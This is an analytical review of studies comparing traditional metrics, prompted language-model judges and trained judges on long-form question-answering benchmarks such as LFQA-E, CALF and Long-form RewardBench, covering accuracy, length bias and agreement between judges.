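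Jahan and colleagues present the regression as an interpretable alternative to language-model judges, without those judges' position and length biases. Swapping the order of two answers shouldn't change which one the regression ranks higher, because it uses only the differences between them. But language models produce six of its nine features, so if they give longer answers higher scores for completeness, the regression inherits that bias. The result supports combining several narrow prompted judgments more than it supports replacing prompted judges.

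Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the evaluators chose the same answers. With accuracies of 68.3% and 69.4%, the regression and GPT-4o could agree on between 38% and 99% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 57%.

The prompted judges differed more in consistency than in accuracy. On sets of three answers to the same question, GPT-4o produced circular preferences 4.7% of the time, Llama-4 12.2% and Gemini 15.3%. Random verdicts would be circular in 25% of all such sets, but the chance rate in this test is higher because Jahan and colleagues leave out sets where the first two verdicts already rule out a circle.

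When the judges disagreed with people, they more often chose the longer answer:

| Judge | Chose the longer answer, people the shorter | Chose the shorter answer, people the longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

If both kinds of error were equally likely, the split would be too uneven to be chance for GPT-4o and Gemini, but it could be chance for Llama-4. However, the split isolates length bias only if people preferred the longer answer in about half of the pairs. If they usually preferred the shorter one, even a judge that made random errors would pick the longer answer in most of its errors.

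Jahan and colleagues also tried to flip ModernBERT's verdicts by altering answers without changing their meaning. Small spelling changes flipped the verdict on 25% of test pairs, and synonyms did so on 15.6%. On the same altered texts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 11% of its original value with the spelling changes and about 3% with the synonyms. The prompted judge was therefore also vulnerable to spelling changes, even though these had been chosen to fool ModernBERT.

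### Training on the test questions

Fan and colleagues tried to improve small judges on LFQA-E without any human labels. They used test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which a model judges the same pair many times, here 32, and treats its most common verdict as correct. Training then rewards the judgments that match it. Fan and colleagues applied this to the English part of the benchmark:

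| Accuracy on the English part (%) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for reasoning | 49.6 | 53.3 |
| Structured prompt | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| TTRL | 63.9 | 68.2 |
| TTRL with a change that keeps outputs varied | 66.5 | 68.6 |

The 3-billion-parameter model gained 10.1 points from a prompt that told it to put its verdict between tags and another 6.8 from reinforcement learning, for a total of 16.9. During training, all 32 judgments soon became identical, which left the model nothing more to learn from, so Fan and colleagues changed the training to keep unlikely outputs possible for longer.

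TTRL does improve accuracy, but perhaps not by improving the model's understanding of answers. Suppose the model gives the correct verdict on a pair 60% of the time before training. The correct verdict will usually win the majority vote that the model is trained to match, so training will push the 60% towards 100%. If the model instead gives the same wrong verdict 60% of the time, training will push it towards always being wrong. Overall accuracy rises if the majority is right more often than a single judgment. It would be useful to compare TTRL with a majority vote of 32 judgments from the untrained model, which might achieve much of the gain.

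Fan and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for the final test. The judge was trained without the human labels, so it didn't memorise the right verdicts, and someone with a fixed set of unlabelled answers could legitimately use the same method. But 66.5% is the accuracy of a judge adapted to these particular pairs. To learn how accurately it would judge answers to next year's exams, researchers would have to train it on some questions and test it on others.

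### Do trained judges generalise?

Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that a fine-tuned judge is a classifier for one task and can't replace GPT-4 as a general-purpose judge. They tested four judges on one another's test sets and on LLMBar, whose adversarial pairs match a correct answer with a wrong one that is longer, more fluent or otherwise superficially more appealing.

| Judge | JudgeLM test (accuracy, %) | PandaLM test (accuracy, %) | Prometheus test (correlation) | Adversarial LLMBar sets (accuracy, %) |
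|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82 | 68 | 0.40 | 23–47 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66 | 69 | 0.42 | 17–43 |
| Auto-J-13B | 78 | 72 | 0.61 | 21–47 |
| Prometheus-13B (7B on LLMBar) | 54 | 45 | 0.86 | 17–33 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 76 | 0.74 | 64–77 |

Prometheus had learned to score single answers, so for the two pairwise tests the researchers had it score each answer and compared the scores. On its own test, Prometheus beat GPT-4, but it did badly on the others. All four trained judges did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, so they must have been choosing the wrong but more attractive answer. Changing the prompt hardly helped. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept to the format they had learned.

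In one counterexample from the table, Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, perhaps because Auto-J was larger and trained on more varied data.

In another experiment in the study, the researchers trained three different models on the same judgments: a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdict, the same model with a classification layer, and DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of the size. On the JudgeLM test, all three were 81–82% accurate and GPT-4 was 84% accurate. But the trained models' verdicts matched one another with an F1 score of 83–85 (100 would be identical) and matched GPT-4's with a score of only about 65. The trained models and GPT-4 were making different choices despite their nearly equal accuracy. Shared training data did more to make judges agree than a shared design, so two trained judges may rank answers alike simply because they learned from the same source.

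These judges were small and are now old, and later results are more mixed. Singh and colleagues trained newer models of 8 and 24 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the correct verdict is certain. Judges trained on answers from weaker models did worse on answers from stronger ones. The choice of training data was part of the cause, since retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on the weaker models' answers. Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, which is another reason not to take the TTRL result as a forecast. These results don't show how large the losses would be on open-ended explanations.

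Broader training may solve some of these problems. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, to make it follow different rubrics and give consistent verdicts whether it scores answers or compares them. The paper reports that this judge matches or beats larger general models on several tests of judging. On the long answers in the English part of LFQA-E, Auto-J was more accurate than GPT-4o, so a trained judge can transfer to some new tasks even if it fails on adversarial ones.

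A developer can also combine a trained judge with a prompted one. Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4 the half of the cases in which JudgeLM's judgments were least certain. This raised average accuracy on four tests from 70% to 78%. GPT-4 alone reached 79% but needed twice as many calls.

### Preferences in creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can recognise good writing when neither text has obvious errors. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, with preferences from trained annotators. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, both close to chance. The paper contrasts these results with 81.8% for reward models that reason before giving a verdict, but that figure comes from one model in one language. The three RM-R1 models averaged about 65% across both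 languages.

| Judge | Kind | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning reward model | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning reward model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning reward model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
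| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 53.1 | 52.0 |

Written reasoning doesn't easily explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did best. Two RM-R1 models of the same size differ by 25 points in English, and o3, which reasons at length, did worse than chance. Doubao and Gemini, which were only prompted, were on average more accurate than two of the three RM-R1 models. Something specific to RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps its starting model or training data, probably matters more than the type of judge it is.

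The scalar average is also uncertain, because two of the four models have the same English average and identical results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Some of the large swings between genres come from small samples. Almost every score for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 pairs.

### Long-form RewardBench

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author, Hui Huang, also led the 2024 study, tested more than 20 judges on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. In four of the five subsets, the judge had to pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The fifth, on mathematical reasoning, used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

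Language models produced the labels for the first four subsets. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each question and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen answer beat the other three. Chen and colleagues object that this could be circular, since a judge may score well because it shares the labellers' biases. GPT-4o showed no obvious advantage as a judge, picking the labelled winner only 47–60% of the time on these subsets. But that result raises another doubt, because GPT-4o often chose a different winner when it compared the answers directly than when it scored them.

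The labelled winners were also longer in every subset. In question answering, they averaged 1,463 tokens, compared with 1,013 for the other answers. Huang and colleagues argue that detail is valuable in long answers. This is plausible, but without human labels nobody can tell how much of the extra length people would have wanted.

The overall scores put trained and prompted judges almost level. A Skywork reward model with only 3 billion parameters came first at 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. The subsets tell a different story:

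| Judge | Question answering (%) | Answers from retrieved documents (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 87.5 | 57.3 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 59.7 | 77.5 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0 | 60.4 | 90.2 |

On question answering, the two newest Skywork models scored 86–88%, and no other judge in the main ranking exceeded 61%. On answers based on retrieved documents, the same two came last. Such a large reversal between similar tasks suggests that the models learned roughly what the labellers rewarded in one subset, rather than a general ability to judge long answers. Gemini's lead on reasoning is easier to explain, since a judge that writes out its working can check each step of a solution.

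Judges that generate text had trouble with the output format. When prompted judges scored each answer separately instead of choosing among the four, they often tied the winner with another answer, which counted as an error. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 53.1%. Skywork-Critic, a critique writer trained to compare pairs, gave no valid verdict in 69% of cases when choosing among four answers and in 74% when scoring them, much as one would expect from the 2024 study.

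Huang and colleagues also tested whether judges detect errors in long text. They generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each, inserting false or harmful passages into one and similar but harmless passages at the same places in the other. GPT-4o was less accurate on longer answers and on errors near the middle. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model was less affected by length, but it detected errors best near the end.

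Finally, they trained judges on pairs of different lengths to test whether short training data hurt performance. Scalar reward models did about equally well on the benchmark regardless of training length, while models that generate their verdicts tended to do better after training on longer answers. Short training pairs may therefore matter less for the Skywork models than for judges that write critiques, though the test labels came from the same kind of automatic process as the training labels.

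## What happened when all three families judged the same answers

Few studies have run traditional metrics, prompted judges and trained judges on the same long answers. The two largest tests are CALF and its successor, LFQA-E, and neither found a family that was always the most accurate. LFQA-E also reports how often particular judges chose the same answer, which accuracy scores alone don't show.

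### CALF

Fan and colleagues released CALF in October 2024. It has 1,476 comparisons of answers to Chinese exam questions, translated into English, and annotators could mark a pair as a tie. The evaluators were seven traditional metrics, three prompt-based methods and three trained judges. The best traditional metric, BARTScore, had an average accuracy of 0.515, and the best trained judge, Auto-J, reached 0.517. GPT-4o reached 0.563 when it reasoned before giving its verdict.

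Random guessing among the three labels would give an accuracy of 0.333. With 1,476 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so BARTScore and Auto-J were effectively tied and GPT-4o was probably ahead of both. But the trained judges ranged from 0.295 to 0.517, so choosing the wrong one could have lowered accuracy by 22 points. Choosing the wrong family but using its best member would have lowered it by at most 5 points.

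The averages are also rough because they give six subjects equal weight, although the subjects have different numbers of pairs. The accuracies for history are the same with and without tied pairs, which can be correct only if history had no ties.

### How Fan and colleagues built LFQA-E

The English half of LFQA-E comes from recent ELI5 threads, with the top-ranked Reddit comment as the reference answer. The Chinese half comes from 2024 local exam papers, and the teachers and professors who wrote the exams also wrote the reference answers. In both halves, Fan and colleagues dropped a reference if either of two annotators rejected it.

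Fan and colleagues give the benchmark's size as 1,625 questions and 7,649 pairs on the conference's web page, but as 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs in the abstract of the full paper. The breakdown by language adds up to the smaller figures, with 1,026 questions and 6,130 pairs in English and 592 questions and 1,193 pairs in Chinese. The accuracies probably refer to this smaller set.

The English half has almost exactly six pairs per question, which is the number of pairs four answers can form. If people wrote two of the four answers and models wrote the other two, two thirds of the English pairs compare a person's answer with a model's. Pairs that share a question aren't independent, so the margin of error for accuracy is between 1 and 3 points on the English pairs and between 3 and 4 on the Chinese pairs.

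The model answers came from Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which are weak by current standards. Fan and colleagues avoided stronger models because annotators would have struggled to tell their answers apart. They also had GPT-4o clean up and paraphrase the human answers, telling it to make them more verbose without adding information. One student had listed four short reasons why Guizhou province's environment is fragile, including "rugged terrain with inconvenient transportation". GPT-4o's version adds that this makes protecting and restoring the environment harder, a link the student hadn't made. Annotators checked 100 paraphrases and found a new key point in only one. Some Reddit answers still read like Reddit posts ("Ohhhhh so many ways"), so the rewriting may have changed the Chinese answers more. The "human" answers there are partly GPT-4o's prose, and GPT-4o is also one of the judges.

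Ten annotators produced the gold labels after reaching 90% consistency on 35 practice items. Two of them labelled each pair, and their agreement (kappa) was about 0.65. Three people with doctorates then judged the pairs by the same procedure to provide a human baseline.

### Accuracy on LFQA-E

Fan and colleagues tested 17 methods, including a rule that picks the longer answer. BARTScore wasn't among them, so ROUGE-1 and BERTScore represent the traditional metrics. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. The last four rows were added later.

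| Evaluator | Kind | English | Chinese | English, no ties | Chinese, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | People | 83.3 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Longer answer | Length rule | 42.8 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| ROUGE-1 | Traditional | 55.5 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 53.8 |
| BERTScore | Traditional | 54.1 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Prompted | 63.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted | 61.2 | 53.0 | 63.4 | 57.6 |
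| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompted | 59.6 | 30.7 | 66.1 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 61.7 | 53.2 | 66.3 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted | 57.9 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| o1-mini | Prompted, reasoning | 62.9 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted, reasoning | 59.6 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama | Scalar reward model | 54.4 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma | Scalar reward model | 56.0 | 48.3 | 58.2 | 52.5 |
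| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning reward model | 64.9 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 56.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning reward model | 65.7 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 57.5 |
| Auto-J-6B | Critique writer | 66.8 | 51.9 | 70.0 | 57.3 |
| Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | Critique writer | 64.2 | 50.1 | 66.5 | 54.1 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | Critique writer | 60.8 | 49.4 | 63.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 64.8 | 60.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 63.3 | 57.9 | – | – |
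| G-Eval with GPT-4o | Prompted, several steps | 68.0 | 55.2 | – | – |
| ChatEval with GPT-4o | Prompted, several agents | 70.7 | 49.9 | – | – |

No evaluator comes close to the human baseline in either language. In English, the most accurate of the original 17 methods was Auto-J, a trained judge, but two Skywork reward models, also from the trained family, were not meaningfully better than ROUGE.

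The longer answer was better in only 42.7% of English pairs with a winner, so always choosing the shorter one would have been right about 57% of the time, level with ROUGE and Skywork-Reward-Llama. In Chinese pairs with a winner, always choosing the longer answer was right 56.9% of the time, close to Auto-J and ahead of both Prometheus models.

One row of results suggests that the English gold labels might favor one answer position. Alongside accuracy, Fan and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels (first better, second better, tie). RM-R1-Qwen's macro-F1 is only 36.4. If the first and second answers won equally often, no evaluator with its accuracy could score below about 41. The two figures are consistent only if the winner was in the same position in at least 57% of the English pairs. Always naming that position would then beat ROUGE, BERTScore and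 both Skywork models. A misprint could also explain the discrepancy, since the average F1 reported for the length rule doesn't match the two numbers it averages.

### The leading family changes with the language

Auto-J had the highest accuracy in the original English results, at 66.8%, followed by the two RM-R1 models. In Chinese, o1-mini led with 58.9%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B, while Auto-J scored below the length rule. Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation between English and Chinese accuracy is about 0.1, so the English results were almost no help in predicting which judges would do well on the Chinese exams.

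Training data might explain part of Auto-J's English lead. That data included human preferences collected for WebGPT, and most of WebGPT's questions came from ELI5, the forum that also supplied the English half of LFQA-E. The questions in LFQA-E are newer, but Auto-J may have learned what makes a good answer on that forum.

The overall winner depends on how one combines the results for the two languages. Fan and colleagues average the accuracies for each language, which puts o1-mini first of the 17 with 60.9% and Auto-J fourth with 59.4%. But English has five times as many pairs as the other language, and if every pair counts equally, Auto-J comes first with 64.4% and o1-mini drops to fifth with 62.2%.

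The methods added later further weaken the case for any one family. GPT-5 averaged 62.5%, more than any of the original methods, and had the best Chinese result in the table. ChatEval, in which several copies of a model discuss the answers, beat Auto-J in English with 70.7% but reached 49.9% in Chinese. ChatEval, G-Eval and the plain prompt all used GPT-4o here, and their English accuracies differed by up to 9 points, so changing the procedure mattered about as much as changing the family. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer prompted judges might do better.

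Small changes in the set-up can also change which judge leads. The main results use a temperature of 1. At 0, o1-mini's Chinese accuracy fell from 58.9% to 5.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's English accuracy fell from 59.6% to 2.7%. Random guessing would do far better, so these judges must mostly have failed to produce a readable verdict. Llama-3.1-70B's Chinese accuracy rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, which suggests that its poor result in the table also reflects failed outputs.

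When Fan and colleagues told the prompted judges to give a final answer without an analysis, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 each lost 6 points in English, while GPT-4o hardly changed. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 improved to 60.0%, just above o1-mini's result with the usual prompt. These differences are small enough to be chance, so coming first in Chinese is weak evidence that one prompted judge is better than the others.

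The judges didn't all receive the same task either. The general models had to pick the answer closer to the reference. The published Prometheus prompt has fields for a question, two answers and a rubric, but not for a reference, and it doesn't allow ties. With Auto-J's prompt, the judge picks the better of two pieces of feedback on a response, or "neither". Fan and colleagues report that they included references for all the models, so they presumably put the reference in one of the existing fields. The comparison therefore tests each judge together with its prompt.

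### Human-written and model-written answers

Fan and colleagues also split the pairs by who wrote the answers: two people, a person and a model, or two models. In English, the reward models were about equally accurate on all three kinds, while other evaluators did worse when a model had written at least one answer. In Chinese, every evaluator did much worse on pairs of model answers. DeepSeek-V3 dropped the most, by 14.2 points.

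The reward models' consistency is less impressive than it sounds, at least for the Skywork models, whose accuracy was already low. Fan and colleagues attribute the Chinese drop to evaluators struggling to separate two similar answers, but they had deliberately chosen similar human answers too. The human answers may still have been easier to separate, because two students with similar marks may have missed different points, whereas two models may make the same obvious points in much the same words.

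A developer comparing two language models needs verdicts on pairs of model answers, and the Chinese results were worst on those pairs. An evaluator's overall accuracy would therefore overstate how useful it is for comparing models.

### What happened without the ties

Fan and colleagues removed the pairs that annotators had called ties to test whether reward models did poorly only because they had learned always to choose a winner. The reward models improved, but so did nearly everything else. Skywork-Reward-Llama gained 3.6 points on average, compared with 3.0 for BERTScore and 4.3 for Auto-J, and the Skywork models stayed near the bottom of the ranking.

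Ties were too rare to explain the low accuracies. Prometheus can answer only A or B, so it gets every tied pair wrong. Excluding those pairs raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 66.5% in English and from 50.1% to 54.1% in Chinese, which implies that ties make up about 3.5% of the English pairs and 7.4% of the Chinese ones. An evaluator that never declares a tie could still reach 96% in English.

Prompted judges could declare a tie but seldom did so correctly. GPT-4o, the best of them, recognised only 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones. Missing ties lowers macro-F1 because the tie label counts for a third of the score, however rare ties are. This is the main reason Auto-J's English macro-F1 is 46.0, far below its accuracy.

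Some of the gains are too large to come from removing ties alone. If GPT-4o had been wrong on every tied English pair, leaving those pairs out would have raised its accuracy from 61.7% to at most 64%, but the published figure is 66.3%. Llama-3.1-70B and o1-mini also gained more than removing ties can explain. Fan and colleagues may have run these judges again or handled failed outputs differently, so comparing prompted judges' results with and without ties doesn't isolate the effect of ties.

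Removing the ties didn't change the leaders, which were still Auto-J in English and o1-mini in Chinese.

### Did the judges choose the same answers?

Fan and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa between the verdicts of six evaluators. In the table below, figures above the diagonal are for English and those below it are for Chinese.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o | o1-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Auto-J | Skywork-Llama |
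|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | – | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.014 | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o | 0.499 | – | 0.425 | 0.398 | 0.077 | −0.021 |
| o1-mini | 0.229 | 0.311 | – | 0.394 | 0.111 | −0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.533 | 0.482 | 0.218 | – | −0.122 | −0.057 |
| Auto-J | 0.508 | 0.472 | 0.242 | 0.541 | – | 0.090 |
| Skywork-Llama | 0.303 | 0.178 | 0.023 | 0.421 | 0.388 | – |

Fan and colleagues conclude that no two evaluators agree closely and that some contradict each other. This conclusion fits the English results better than the Chinese ones. In English, GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 agreed moderately with one another, with kappas of about 0.4. All the other kappas were below 0.2, and four were negative.

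Much of the low agreement in English is expected, because the judges were right only 57–70% of the time. If their errors were independent, no kappa would be above about 0.14. Three of the judges agreed with one another more than that, so they must share many errors or preferences. Auto-J was the most accurate of the six in English, yet it agreed with DeepSeek-V3 less often than chance would predict.

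Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o had the same prompt and references, but the kappa between them was 0.50 in Chinese and only 0.06 in English. Both were right on about two thirds of the English pairs with a winner, so they must have made largely different mistakes. A mix-up in matching the two sets of verdicts could also produce a kappa near 0, so the data is worth checking before relying on Qwen's English figures.

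In Chinese, Qwen, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Auto-J all agreed with one another at kappas of 0.47–0.54. The highest kappa of all was between a trained judge, Auto-J, and a prompted one, DeepSeek-V3. The judges agreed more than in English but were right less often, so much of their agreement must have been on wrong verdicts. At this lower accuracy, independent errors would produce kappas no higher than about 0.07. The most accurate judge, o1-mini, had some of the lowest kappas.

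Averages by family show the same contrast. In English, kappa averaged 0.22 between two prompted judges and 0.02 between a prompted and a trained judge. In Chinese, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, so agreement hardly depended on whether the two judges belonged to the same family.

Neither matrix includes a traditional metric, although Fan and colleagues name ROUGE among the evaluators for this analysis. The accuracies alone don't show how often ROUGE agreed with the other evaluators. On English pairs with a winner, ROUGE (57.5% accurate) and Auto-J (70.0%) could have chosen the same answer anywhere from 28% to 88% of the time.

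### Why CALF gave a different impression

In CALF, Fan and colleagues found that evaluators built on language models agreed well with one another and leaned slightly towards the longer answer, while traditional metrics diverged. This agreement seems to conflict with the low kappas in LFQA-E, mostly those in its English half. Four of the six judges agreed fairly well on the Chinese half, which consists of exam answers, as CALF does.

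The choice of statistic can make the contrast look larger. With evenly split verdicts, a kappa of 0.5 is the same as 75% raw agreement, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that is good or low.

Close pairs are a weaker explanation. They should reduce agreement in general, but Fan and colleagues chose similar answers for both halves of LFQA-E, so closeness doesn't obviously explain why the English kappas are so much lower. CALF doesn't look like an easy test either, since its best evaluator was right on only 56% of pairs.

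Rounding may explain some of the divergence between traditional metrics in CALF, where Fan and colleagues rounded scores to two decimals. BERTScore's values lie close together, so two answers might score 0.853 and 0.848, which both round to 0.85 and become a tie. If their ROUGE scores were 0.31 and 0.28, the first answer would still win on ROUGE, and the two metrics would disagree even though the first answer scored higher on both before rounding. Under LFQA-E's three-decimal rule, the first answer would win on both. Rounding can't explain the low kappas between prompted judges, because they give verdicts and not scores.

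A shared preference for longer answers could also have raised agreement in CALF. In LFQA-E, that preference would have made judges slightly more accurate on the Chinese exams but less accurate on the English pairs.

### The same judges on other benchmarks

Fan and colleagues also compared LFQA-E with older test sets, including Xu and colleagues' expert judgments. On that set, six prompted judges agreed with the experts between 66% (DeepSeek-V3) and 74% (Qwen2.5-32B) of the time. All six did better than the five traditional metrics, which had reached 57–62% on these answers, but several did little better than the length rule, which had reached 68%.

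The reward models did much worse on LFQA-E than on tests designed for reward models. On two such tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama judged 72% and 73% of pairs correctly, but it averaged only 54% on LFQA-E. Fan and colleagues had chosen the Skywork models for their high RewardBench rankings, which proved a poor guide to how well they would judge these answers.

| Prompted judge | LFQA-E average (%) | Xu and colleagues' expert pairs (%) | Feedback-Bench (%) |
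|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 68.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.1 | 74.2 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.7 | 68.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.1 | 72.7 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9 | 65.8 | 83.6 |

GPT-5 ranked last of these six judges on Feedback-Bench, another test set for judges, but first on LFQA-E. LFQA-E is harder, but the six judges' scores span only 6.6 points on it, compared with 18.8 on Feedback-Bench. This weakens Fan and colleagues' argument that the lower scores on LFQA-E make it better at separating strong judges.

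### Two smaller comparisons in Portuguese

Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues also compared all three families in *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems*. They built two systems that answer consultants' technical questions from a company's documents, one with GPT-4o-mini and one with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected 50 real questions. Experts at the company wrote the reference answers and judged the systems' answers, with one expert making each judgment.

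People preferred Gemini's answer 75% of the time. Prometheus 2 preferred it 60% of the time when it compared the answers directly, and the prompted judge, a general model with a few examples in its prompt, preferred it 73.3% of the time. Prometheus 2 matched people on 80% of individual comparisons and the prompted judge on only 60%, even though the prompted judge's overall preference rate was closer to the human one.

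The 60% agreement is about what chance would produce. If two judges prefer Gemini at rates of 75% and 73.3%, they will agree on about 62% of pairs even if their verdicts are unrelated. If the published percentages are accurate, kappa with people is about −0.04 for the prompted judge and about 0.56 for Prometheus 2. The prompted judge found the right winner overall but gave almost no useful information about individual answers.

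Prometheus 2 did much worse when it scored answers one at a time. It gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 to GPT-4o-mini and 4.0 to Gemini, while people gave them 3.5 and 4.5. Its ranking of the two systems therefore depended on the format. BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore all put Gemini first, as people did, although with only two systems a metric would get the order right half the time by chance. Miyaji and colleagues don't report how often these metrics matched people on individual questions.

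The sample is only 50 questions, and some of the percentages can't be based on all of them (for example, 75% of 50 is 37.5). Ties or failed judgments may have reduced the number of comparisons, so the gap between 80% and 60% is suggestive at best.

*The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (Junqueira and Moreira, 2026) compared traditional metrics, a GPT-4o judge and people, but no trained judge. Four models answered 50 questions about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change from a supporting text. The prompt limited each answer to one short sentence, so these aren't long answers, but the study shows a disagreement over length. The Brazilian model Sabiá-3 often ignored the limit and wrote more. People rated it higher for the extra detail, while word-overlap metrics gave it lower scores.

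Junqueira and Moreira describe this as a human bias towards detail over following instructions. The rating form may be a simpler explanation. People rated correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity, so an answer lost no marks for breaking the length limit and could gain some for completeness. The metrics, by contrast, compared each answer with a short reference, so extra words that didn't match could lower the score even if they were correct. GPT-4o received the supporting text instead of the reference, so it could recognise correct details that the reference left out.

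## How question type and answer length change the result

The evaluators that performed best on Reddit questions did not perform best on Chinese exams, but those two sets also differ in language and references. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of question type more clearly. Seven language models answered questions from three datasets, and people rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness. Traditional metrics and prompted judges scored the same answers, but the study included no trained judges. The human ratings work out to one per quality per answer, so they can't show how closely two annotators would have agreed.

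### Open and closed questions

ANTIQUE contains open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, and WikiEval has factual questions from 50 Wikipedia pages. ASQA's questions are factual but ambiguous, so a good answer has to cover several interpretations, each with its own short answer.

The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The first figure is the one Xian and colleagues label "Average", and the figure in brackets is the ordinary mean of their correlations for the seven models.

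| Evaluator | ANTIQUE | WikiEval | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.08 (0.06) | 0.56 (0.57) | 0.11 (0.18) |
| BERTScore | −0.24 (0.02) | 0.56 (0.56) | 0.16 (0.20) |
| Exact match | – | – | 0.41 (0.43) |
| GPT-4 judge, plain prompt | 0.83 (0.61) | 0.51 (0.48) | 0.42 (0.41) |
| GPT-4 judge, fine-grained prompt | 0.85 (0.71) | 0.49 (0.46) | 0.55 (0.55) |

On the open-ended questions, the fine-grained judge followed the human ratings closely and ROUGE-L was useless. On WikiEval, it is safer to call the result a draw. ROUGE-L came out ahead, but its lead is small for a test with only 50 questions, and it disappears with Kendall's tau, which is 0.43 for both ROUGE-L and the fine-grained judge and 0.44 for the plain judge.

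Traditional metrics and judges agree more on closed questions because good answers to them vary less. If a question asks when and why a bridge collapsed, most good answers will contain the same date, the same names and much the same cause. Shared words are then a fair sign of shared content, so a metric that counts words and a judge that assesses content reward similar answers. On an open question, overlap with the reference depends largely on which of many good answers the writer happened to choose.

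Traditional metrics can do badly even on factual questions. On ASQA, ROUGE-L did badly, while exact match nearly equalled the plain GPT-4o judge and beat Claude 3.5 (0.33) and Gemini 2.0 (0.32). In this test, exact match checks whether the long answer contains the short correct ones, which makes it a crude measure of coverage. ROUGE-L gives those few words no more weight than the hundred around them. A traditional metric can therefore come close to a judge on long answers if someone has already picked out the facts that matter.

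Xian and colleagues also sorted the ANTIQUE questions by type. The three judges beat ROUGE-L and BERTScore on every type, but did worse than usual on questions that call for evidence or personal experience. Their scores tracked informativeness slightly better than correctness, perhaps because a missing explanation is easier to notice than a false one. The smaller categories have little data. Comparison questions, for example, supplied 77 answers, from seven models answering about 11 questions each.

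### What the "Average" rows measure

The "Average" figures can't be means of the seven correlations, weighted or not, because some fall outside the range of those correlations. BERTScore's lowest correlation for any model on ANTIQUE is −0.10, but its "Average" is −0.24. The plain judge's highest is 0.75, but its "Average" is 0.83.

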